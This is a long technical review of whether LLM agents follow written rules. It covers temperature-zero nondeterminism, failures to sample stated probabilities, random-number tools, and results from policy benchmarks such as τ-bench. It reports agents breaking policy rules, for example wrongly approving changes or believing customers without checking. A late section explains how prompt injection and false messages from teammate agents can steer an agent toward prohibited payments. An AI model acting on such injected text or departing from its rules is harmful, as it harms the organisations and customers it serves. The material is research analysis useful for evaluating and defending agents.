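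Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

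Fixing the seed does not guarantee repeatable output, because the same random draw can select a different token when the probabilities shift slightly. OpenAI promised only a best effort at repeatable output when it documented its seed setting in 2023. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration match.

The effect on single answers is often small. When *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on maths questions with greedy decoding, between 1.2% and 2.3% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *MemCode* (2026), three repeated runs of a question-answering system at temperature zero scored 1,200, 1,199 and 1,210 out of 1,540.

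Agents have more opportunities to diverge, since each action affects what they see next. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared pairs of agent runs with the same prompt, tools and step limit at temperature zero. Of 180 pairs, 100 produced identical output, and 43 of the other 80 already differed at the first step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on 500 software problems. At temperature zero, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, although some of that variation may have come from the environment rather than the model.

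A software update can change a model's text much more than rerunning the model does. Verma switched between two libraries that compute attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its context. This changed the greedy output for 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Repeated runs of one model with the same library differed on only 0.86% of prompts.

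For most purposes, it is safest to treat a served agent as stochastic even at temperature zero. The induced policy is then an average over the batches that might include its requests.

### Determinism is not correctness

A fully deterministic policy has a departure rate of either 0 or 1 at each history. If greedy decoding leads agent A to the mistaken comparison, A will approve the forbidden payment every time it reaches that history. This could happen even if only 5% of sampled outputs contain the mistake. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, and correct reasoning may be spread over so many wordings that none of them starts with that token.

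Temperature zero can also make an agent less capable, and there is no general reason to expect the most repeatable setting to be the most accurate. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 (63.5%) and at zero (63.8%).

### When a team benefits from randomness

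Agents with full histories never need to randomise in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. Under any random joint policy, each agent can draw an action for every history it might reach before the process starts. This doesn't change the probability of any outcome, but each agent now follows a deterministic policy chosen at random. The team's expected return J is then an average over deterministic joint policies, so at least one of them does at least as well as the random policy.

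The best deterministic joint policy may give the agents different roles. Suppose payment agents A and B have identical invoices, have both read $14,000, and must each approve or decline at the next step. The best joint policy has one agent approve and the other decline, which earns 1 point. If both must use the same deterministic policy, they earn 0 by declining or −98 by approving. Suppose instead that each approves with probability q. Exactly one approves with probability 2q(1 − q), and both approve with probability q², so the expected return is

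2q(1 − q) − 98q² = 2q − 100q²

The maximum is 0.01 points, at q = 0.01. Randomising is slightly better than declining, but assigning roles in the prompts yields a hundred times as many points.

A shared seed would remove even that small gain. If both agents run the same model on identical contexts with the same seed, their random choices will match, barring numerical differences. They would both approve 1% of the time, for an expected return of −0.98. The product formula for a joint policy assumes independent draws, so agents that are supposed to randomise separately need different seeds.

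Randomness is more valuable when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. With a different scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure matters for code that has to pass a test, and the 15.5% figure matters for irreversible payments, where every attempt has to be right.

Agents that learn from trial and error also need variety. Szot and colleagues used a higher temperature when a model wrote a short description of its strategy than when it generated actions. In a coding task, a model trained with this method and with feedback on earlier strategies reached a success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best alternative they tested.

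### Opponents and Kuhn's theorem

An opponent can exploit a predictable agent. For example, suppose an agent audits two accounts while a thief steals from one of them. The agent fetches a bank statement on the first day and a ledger on the second, and it catches the thief only if both come from the account with the theft. The thief knows the agent's policy but not its random choices. If the policy is deterministic, the thief can always avoid capture. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start and fetches both documents from the chosen account, it catches the thief half the time. To follow this rule, an LLM has to produce something close to a fair coin toss, which it may not do reliably.

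The agent could get the same result by randomising at each step. On the first day it picks X or Y with equal probability, and on the second it checks its history and picks the same account. Game theorists call a random choice among complete plans a mixed strategy, and separate random choices at each history a behavioural strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if an agent remembers everything it has observed and done, which is called perfect recall, then every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind that gives each outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

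To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, consider the plans that would have taken all the agent's own actions in history h. Then

π(a | h) = (total probability of those plans that choose a at h) / (total probability of those plans)

In the audit, the two plans are "X on both days" and "Y on both days", each with probability ½. After the agent chooses X on the first day, only the first plan is still possible, so it chooses X again with probability 1. Conversely, a stochastic policy can be converted into a random choice of plan by drawing an action for every history in advance, as in the argument about deterministic teams.

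The equivalence fails if the agent forgets its first choice, for instance because the scaffold has cut the first tool call from the context. Its second choice then cannot depend on the first. If it picks X with probability p on the first day and q on the second, it catches a thief who steals from X with probability pq, and one who steals from Y with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The thief will choose whichever account gives the lower probability. The agent does best with p = q = ½, which catches the thief a quarter of the time. A scaffold could restore the original 50% by tossing the coin itself and writing the chosen plan into the context on both days.

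Deleting private reasoning would do no such damage, provided the tool calls and their results remain, because perfect recall concerns only actions and observations.

An agent that forgets can also do better by randomising at each step. Sinha and Mahajan's agent with no memory is an example. Each of its deterministic plans repeats one action forever, so choosing among them at the start does not help.

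## If the rule states probabilities, does the agent follow them?

Some written rules ask an agent to randomise, such as by choosing X with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.7. Designers want this when an opponent could exploit predictable choices, as in the audit example, or when identical agents should not all do the same thing. LLMs mostly don't follow such rules easily, even though they already sample their output. In recent experiments, models that reasoned before answering picked the more likely action almost every time. They followed the stated probabilities closely once they could request a random number from a tool.

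### Six models and nine probabilities

The best evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), in which Foster gave six models a task with no opponent and no payoffs. The prompt offered two letters and instructed the model to choose one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. The nine values of π were 1/100, 1/10, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 9/10 and 99/100.

LLMs often favour certain letters, or whichever option comes first. To separate these preferences from the response to π, Foster wrote each prompt in 12 versions, combining three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the letters to the probabilities and two listing orders. The models made every decision in a new conversation. At each probability, each of the three open-weight models made 480 decisions and each of the three commercial models made 120.

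With two actions, the total variation distance is the gap between the stated probability and the agent's actual one. Foster reports the mean absolute error, which is the average of this gap over the nine probabilities. Even a perfect sampler would have an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points with 120 decisions per probability and 1.3 with 480, because a finite number of choices rarely matches the target exactly.

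When the prompt asked for reasoning first, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 9,600 of their decisions with unequal probabilities. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, compared with about 166 expected from sampling from the stated probabilities. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it in 46 of 3,840, compared with about 666 expected.

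An agent that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly at π = 1/2, would have a mean absolute error of 15.4 points. The six models' errors were between 15.5 and 18.7 points, so this habit accounts for most of their error. The rest comes from π = 1/2, where neither letter is more likely and the models follow other preferences. In that case, Luna chose the letter named in the rule 84% of the time. An audit agent with the same bias would have only a 16% chance, instead of 50%, of catching a thief who steals from the account the rule doesn't name. Gemini's average was 51%, but its rate depended on list order, at 35% when the named letter came first and 67% when it came second.

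Reasoning did not help the models follow the stated probabilities. Qwen3.8's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned. Gemma 4 always chose the more likely letter, whether or not it reasoned. Answering immediately, Nemotron chose the named letter 56% of the time even when π was 1/100. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's error from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but none of the open-weight models matched the stated probabilities at any temperature.

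Older models behaved in much the same way. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" nearly every time when the probability was 49% and switched to "1" once it passed 50%. They were clearly responding to the number. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the word "sun" to "moon" at equal odds, yet it never chose "sun" when the stated probability was 49%.

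An agent that departs from the stated probabilities can be exploited, even when the prompt explains the danger. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told a patrol agent to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit its choices. An attacker who knows the agent's probabilities will attack the server it inspects least, and succeeds 75% of the time if the agent follows the rule. The attacker's success rate was 97% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

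### When the agent sees its past choices

An agent that remembers its earlier choices could use them to correct its frequencies. Foster tested this with sequences of ten decisions, listing all previous choices in the prompt. At π = 1/2, the overall shares of five models moved to between 49% and 55%.

The five models achieved this mainly by alternating. They switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce that split in about 12. At π = 1/3, Gemma 4 seemed to aim for a fixed count. It chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and independent draws would again do so in about 12. When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

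The rule gives the same probabilities at every history. An agent that alternates between letters matches them on average, but at any given history it is nearly certain to choose a particular letter, so an opponent who saw its last choice can usually predict the next.

Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction when they asked for two answers in one reply. When the prompt set the probability of "1" at 49%, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". When they asked for ten answers with a 15% probability of "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than would be expected by chance.

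### Why token sampling does not produce the stated mix

For an agent to choose X with probability 0.3, its random token draws have to lead to X in 30% of runs.

An agent that answers immediately with a single token will follow a rule to choose X with probability 0.3 if the model gives the token for X that probability, but models often give it a very different one. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678.

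Changing the temperature cannot fix such errors in general. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that GPT-4o's scores for its two most likely tokens sometimes differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes one token exp(14), or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the other. A 70/30 mix needs a ratio of 7/3, so the temperature T would have to satisfy 14/T = ln(7/3), which gives T ≈ 16.5, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2 for the model.

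When an agent reasons before acting, its action probabilities are averages over the reasoning texts it might produce. Gu and colleagues point out that the reasoning may already have settled the answer before the model writes it. Each text then leads almost certainly to one action, so an action's probability depends on how often the reasoning ends in it. Token sampling varies the wording, but if the model concludes in nearly every run that Y is likelier and should therefore be chosen, it will nearly always choose Y. To follow the rule, the agent would have to choose X in 30% of runs, but it has no reason to choose X in those runs rather than in others.

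The reasoning texts Foster collected fit this account. In a keyword search, 88% of Nemotron's texts and 68% of Qwen3.8's contained statements that the model cannot randomise. The search also found an imagined draw, such as a coin landing on one side, in 64.5% of Gemma 4's texts. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter, so these imagined draws evidently did not affect how often it chose each letter.

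The models usually interpret the rule correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the target distribution in a single reply, its answer differed from the target by a total variation distance of 0.03 on average. When they asked for one sample per call, the distance was 0.52. Instructing the model to work through a sampling algorithm only reduced this to 0.48, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model had to generate it itself. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls.

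Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For the open model OLMo-2, Jang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.24 after pretraining, rising to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three further stages. They suggest that rewarding single answers encourages a model to repeat its best one. However, the raw models did not sample reliably either.

Different training can partly reverse the damage. Arabi and colleagues had their small model generate 64 answers to each prompt, then rewarded answers that were too rare in the group and penalised those that were too common. The probability of "Heads" in their coin example fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still eight times too high. On types of distribution not seen in training, the model's error beyond that of a perfect sampler fell by 36%.

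### A random-number tool

A tool can supply the random draw that the model fails to make. In Foster's experiment, the tool returns only a number between 0 and 1, so the agent still has to decide to request the number, compare it with π and accept the result. All three commercial models used the tool in every decision with stated probabilities, and the open-weight models used it in more than 99% of them. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

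| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce, and a few are smaller. In almost every decision, the agent chose the named letter if the number was below π, or followed an equivalent procedure.

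Whether an agent follows the stated probabilities depends partly on where its random numbers come from. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models generate them by writing and running Python code. The models called a standard random function without setting a seed, and the results were nearly the same each time, probably because the software that ran the code restarted from a fixed seed. Two payment agents with this setup could draw the same number and both approve. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. Asking the model to invent a seed brought the bias back.

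Putting a fresh random number directly into the prompt also worked. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters then chose among ten digits evenly enough that a statistical test detected no bias. The scaffold can therefore draw the random number even if the agent has no tools.

### String Seed of Thought

A prompt alone can also get a model to sample much better. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from that string. The models mostly worked out the calculation themselves, often by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by some number. For a 30/70 choice, the model could divide by 10 and choose the 30% option if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

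The method works because many random draws affect the string before the model settles on an answer, and the sum evens out small biases in the characters. Suppose that each character independently has an even code with probability 0.6. The sum of n codes is then even with probability

½ × (1 + 0.2ⁿ)

The probability is 60% for one character, 52% for two and 50.4% for three. Misaki and Akiba extend the result to any number of options, provided the characters are independent and most of them are not heavily biased. They also prove that a suitable hash function, which is a more elaborate calculation on the string, can give nearly even choices when the characters are correlated.

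The experiments used five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average total variation distance over repeated sets of 100 choices, for a 30/70 choice and for a choice among nine options with unequal probabilities. An ordinary random-number generator scored 0.040 on the first and 0.128 on the second.

| Model | 30/70, plain prompt | 30/70, with string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, with string |
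| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write very long reasoning, came close to the random-number generator. The others improved a lot but fell short of it. GPT-4o was among those that improved, although Jang and colleagues found that a sampling algorithm hardly helped it. A likely explanation is that their algorithm relied on a single made-up number, while the string spreads the randomness over many characters.

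The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in past moves. A model that used a string broke even on average. The same model lost when the prompt told it to vary its moves but did not ask for a string.

The method can fail in several ways. Very short strings contain too little randomness, and long ones lead to arithmetic mistakes. With nine options, DeepSeek-R1's distance was 0.446 with 8 characters, 0.141 with about 26 and 0.264 with about 142. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse on a fair coin with the string than without it. QwQ-32B started 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7, which did harm only when the model used only the first character. It did this in 50 replies. In 45 of them the string started with 7, and the model chose tails in 43 of those 45.

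The model also generates the string by token sampling, so agents that share a context and a seed will normally still make the same choice. A tool that supplies independent draws avoids both this problem and the arithmetic on long strings, so it is better where available.

### Choosing a mix as well as carrying it out

In the experiments so far, the prompt stated the probabilities. Foster also had the six models play asymmetric matching pennies, where the agent has to work out suitable probabilities for itself. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. The table lists Row's prize first and Column's second. In it, u is a base amount and k is 2, 4 or 8.

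| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other cannot gain by favouring either action. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects pu + 2(1 − p)u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u from Right. These are equal when p = ½. The same calculation with Row's prizes gives a probability of 1/k for Column playing Left. A larger k should therefore change Column's mix but not Row's.

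As Row, the models responded to their own prize instead. With no tool and k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects made the same mistake in the experiment that Foster adapted, where 96% chose Top.

Many of the models had worked out the equilibrium. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. Of these, 45 gave the correct mix, but all 48 then justified a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 compared the equilibrium to flipping a coin, wrote "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Yang and Zhang found the same gap between stated probabilities and actual choices in a biology task. Five models concluded that they should assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A 40% of the time, but then almost always assigned it to gene B.

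Choosing one action is not necessarily a mistake in a single game, because Foster's prompt did not include an instruction to randomize, and both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. It becomes a disadvantage when the opponent can predict the choice, for example from watching other copies of the same model. Two copies with the same prompt usually chose the same action. As Row with reasoning and no tool, they did so at least 83% of the time in every game, except for Gemini at k = 4. In equilibrium they would do so half the time.

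To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, then measured how well that action did against the other half. The table gives the gains as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k. It also shows how often each model used the random-number tool at k = 4 and k = 8.

| Model | Used the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
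| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the estimated gain against Luna is almost the same as the one against Qwen3.8, and is less certain only because Foster collected fewer replies from the commercial models.

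Gemma 4 and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the two actions look equally good, but rarely when a larger prize made Top look better. Nemotron used the tool almost every time but often chose the wrong probabilities. As Column, it played Left 33% of the time at k = 4, where the equilibrium probability is 25%, and 31% of the time at k = 8, where it is 12.5%.

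Foster therefore recommends that a user who knows the right probabilities state them in the prompt and also supply the tool. If the user lets the agent choose the probabilities, testing how often it picks each action can reveal a bias, but someone still has to correct it.

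## If the rule states what to do, does the agent keep to it?

Most written rules require an action under some condition ("if X, do Y") or prohibit one ("never do Z"), without mentioning probabilities. The best current agents rarely take a prohibited action in tests. But they still fail many tasks that involve a long written policy, and an agent that handles a task correctly once may fail on the next run with the same prompt.

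### Benchmarks with a written policy

The best-known tests of this kind are based on τ-bench, a benchmark from the AI company Sierra. An LLM plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight, and the agent has a policy in ordinary prose and tools that read and change the company's database. The successor, τ²-bench, covers an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Some of its tasks require the agent to refuse the request and others to make the right change, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that frontier models routinely complete more than 80% of such tasks on the first try.

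*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor, τ-Banking, as a Dec-POMDP with the agent and the customer as its two players. The bank's policies, products and procedures are spread over 698 documents. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and a run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The best model completed 25.5% of tasks at the release in March 2026. Sierra later measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so the last figure may not be strictly comparable.

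*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, which has 507 tasks from five businesses, including a car insurer and a bank's internal IT desk. The policies run from 945 to 3,684 words. The simulated users are cooperative but reveal some facts only if the agent asks. Programs then check the database for missing, wrong or extra changes. Each model tried every task 20 times.

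### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated tries let researchers measure pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent tries, averaged over tasks. The metric pass@k instead counts a task as completed if at least one of the k tries succeeds.

If an agent completes a task with probability q, it succeeds k times in a row with probability qᵏ. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent completes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Then

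pass^1 = (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70

pass^4 = (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.36

Raising the average to the fourth power would give only 0.24. The two calculations agree only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. For the same agent, pass@4 is about 0.97.

In practice q is unknown. If the agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the usual estimate is the share of all sets of k tries, drawn from those n, that contain only successes. With three successes in four tries, three of the six pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.5.

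| Benchmark | Model | One try | Every try | Tries (k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks 20 times in a row, and it succeeded about 36% of the time on the other 266. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which a company could identify by repeated testing. Qwen3.8-27B's failures are more spread out. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time.

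### What a failed task says about the rule

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, so subtracting the pass rate from one does not give the departure rate. Li and colleagues classed tool use as the main problem in 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures on Thinkingbox-Bench, such as not recovering from a failed lookup. Wrong changes to the database were the main problem in only 2.0% of its failures, compared with 27.8% for the older o3-pro.

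*BizAgentBench* (2026) separately scores process requirements and protection requirements, which roughly correspond to "do Y" and "never do Z". Depending on the model, 18.7% to 96.0% of runs met all the process requirements, and 87.3% to 100% met all the protection requirements. Every model did worse on the process requirements. Some gap is expected because an agent that gives up early will miss required steps but is unlikely to do anything prohibited.

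Claude Opus 5 met both kinds of requirement in 48 of 50 runs. It passed 32 runs overall, so 16 of those 48 runs failed only on the goal or on how the task ended. Its estimated departure rate is about 4% per run, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%. GPT-6 Sol had a similar overall score of 61.3%, which fell to 40.0% over three tries.

An agent can also pass a task after departing from a rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an agent that claimed a $200 gift card covered a fare difference of $192 and tried to make the change. The airline's system rejected the change because the balance was too low. The database was still correct at the end, so the agent passed.

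Other tools would have let a mistake through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a cancellation tool that checks only whether a reservation exists, so it cancels the reservation and reports no error even when the policy forbids the cancellation. Similarly, the bank in the payment example would process a payment that breaks the $10,000 limit and report no error.

### When the rule is ambiguous or silent

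Some failures come from the policy's wording. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 points in τ²-bench's airline and retail policies where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, one airline clause prohibits changes to basic economy flights, while another lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused.

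Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps of this kind. Three models completed 37% of those tasks on average, compared with 51% of the rest, and their results on the seven varied more between runs. GPT-5 did best on the other tasks, completing 64.5%, but completed only 32.1% of these. Cao argues that the scores on these tasks partly reflect whether a model's reading of the policy matches the benchmark author's. Difficulty alone would not easily explain why the strongest model lost the most, although seven tasks is a small sample. The τ³-bench developers later revised all seven tasks but not the policy. One revised task permits the upgrade-then-change route, and another requires a refusal.

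In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that breaks the text of a policy from one that obeys a text that doesn't express what the organisation wanted. Here, a written rule means the rule as its author intended it, so both agents depart from it, but the two problems need different remedies. In one of their examples, the policy text offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel", but the intended rule also covers customers who complain and keep their booking.

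Gemini 3 Pro completed 66% of the original airline tasks, but only 1% of new tasks built around such gaps. With a clarification added for each gap, it completed 90% of the new tasks, and its pass^4 was 87%. The model could evidently follow the intended rule consistently once the text stated it.

Choi and colleagues started from tasks that four frontier models had consistently failed, so the 1% is not a typical failure rate. They also took the intended rules from the benchmark's answer key, in places where others had treated the key as mistaken and the policy as correct.

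### When the agent misjudges the condition

The agent with the gift card misjudged whether a condition held, as payment agent A sometimes did when it compared the wrong balance with $10,000. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for rule violations in the τ-bench runs of 15 models. The most common violations were wrong amounts, such as incorrect charges and refunds.

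Shi and colleagues separated finding the rules from applying them. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of τ-Banking tasks when it had to search the documents itself. When they put exactly the necessary documents into its context, it still completed only 39.7%.

They also used LLMs to explain the failed runs, and traced about 14.5% of failures to products and policies that affect one another and about 5% to steps done in the wrong order. For example, the bank rejects any request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent can fail by handling a customer's requests in the order they arrive. In another 4%, the agent believed the customer without checking. In one task, the system reports that a dispute is under review, the customer then claims that all disputes have been approved, and many agents pay out the credit.

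### When the agent represents the right answer but does not act on it

An agent may also have the information it needs and still choose the wrong action. Researchers look for such information with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text).

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on a small grid, where the agent sees only neighbouring cells, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They worked out which available action was better at each point and trained probes to identify it from the models' hidden states. On new examples from the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, while the agent was right and the probe wrong in less than 2%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44%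 of cases, and only the agent in 8% to 13%. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe on correct answers and it may compute part of the answer itself. Two results suggest that the probe was not computing the whole answer here. The grid probe still ranked moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour, where moving closer to the goal fails. Luo and colleagues also changed the agent's choices by altering its hidden states in ways associated with differences in value, which raised one model's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a maximum of 1. However, altering the states along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect.

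*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports two gaps in games with hidden information, including a form of poker. The first is between what the agent observes and what it believes. In four of five comparisons, probes gave more accurate estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, than the model did when asked. The second is between belief and action. Choosing the best action for the probe's estimate would have earned more in about 95% of games. The estimate influenced the model's choices more when it was written into the prompt, but this did not consistently increase the model's winnings. Giving an agent the relevant fact may therefore not be enough to improve its play.

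Both experiments used open-weight models much less capable than frontier models. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues also told the models to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. Neither experiment tested written rules, so it is unknown how often this kind of failure makes an agent depart from one. In the payment example, agent A would approve the invoice even though its hidden states encode that only $8,000 would remain. Foster saw something similar in models that did reason, when they worked out the right probabilities for a game and then argued for a single action.

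### Longer contexts and different wording

The same rule can have less effect when more text surrounds it. Shi and colleagues put the whole τ-Banking knowledge base, about 195,000 tokens, into the context. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro completed about 12% of tasks, compared with about 33% when the context held only the necessary documents. The extra documents describe similar products and procedures, so distraction may have caused the drop as much as length did.

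Long interactions cause further problems. In repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and that their beliefs moved further from Bayes' rule as play continued, even though the prompts were short. Success in Choi and colleagues' tasks also dipped when a task included digressions or a second request, even with the clarified rule. And if the scaffold summarises a long conversation, the rule may disappear from the context. These results give good reason to expect compliance to decline in long conversations. Measuring the decline directly would require testing the same decision under the same rule at different points in a conversation.

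Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest ones generally did slightly better. The trouble with paraphrases is surprising because most of the models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data. The experiment reworded tasks, not policies, and rewording a policy could have a larger or smaller effect.

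### Why received text can change what an agent does

*Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) points out that written rules "do not execute themselves". They help only if the model can interpret and apply them in context.

An ordinary payment program keeps its limit in code and reads invoices as data, so an invoice can't change the limit unless the program has a bug. An LLM agent lacks this separation because the model receives the rule and the invoice in the same sequence of tokens.

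Special markers show the model where each part of its input begins and ends. Developers also train models to prioritize system instructions over users' messages and to treat tool results as information, not commands. But this priority is a learned tendency that makes some outputs less likely without ruling them out, so a sentence in an invoice can still raise the probability of an action that the rule prohibits.

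In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text that works as an instruction where an agent will read it, such as a web page or document. In a team, the effect can spread because an agent that reads a harmful document may pass its contents on to another agent, which sees them as a message from a teammate rather than text from a stranger.

False information can do damage even if the recipient follows its rule perfectly. If agent B tells agent A that the account has just received another $20,000, A may approve a payment that would be permissible if the message were true. A would need to check the balance itself to avoid this, since following its rule more strictly would not help.

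Ordinary benchmark scores are weak evidence of how an agent behaves under deliberate attack. The simulated users in Thinkingbox-Bench are cooperative, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements. A benchmark averages the departure rate over the histories its tasks produce, while an attacker looks for a history where the rate is high. The average can be low even if the rate is close to 1 at the history the attacker chooses.

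### Do newer models and clearer rules solve the problem?

Newer models usually do better. On Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on one try, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, lower than the older GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. Among the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the most recent broke rules markedly less often, and serious violations were rare.

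Consistency has improved much less. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Average scores remained low even for frontier models, which the researchers ran at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

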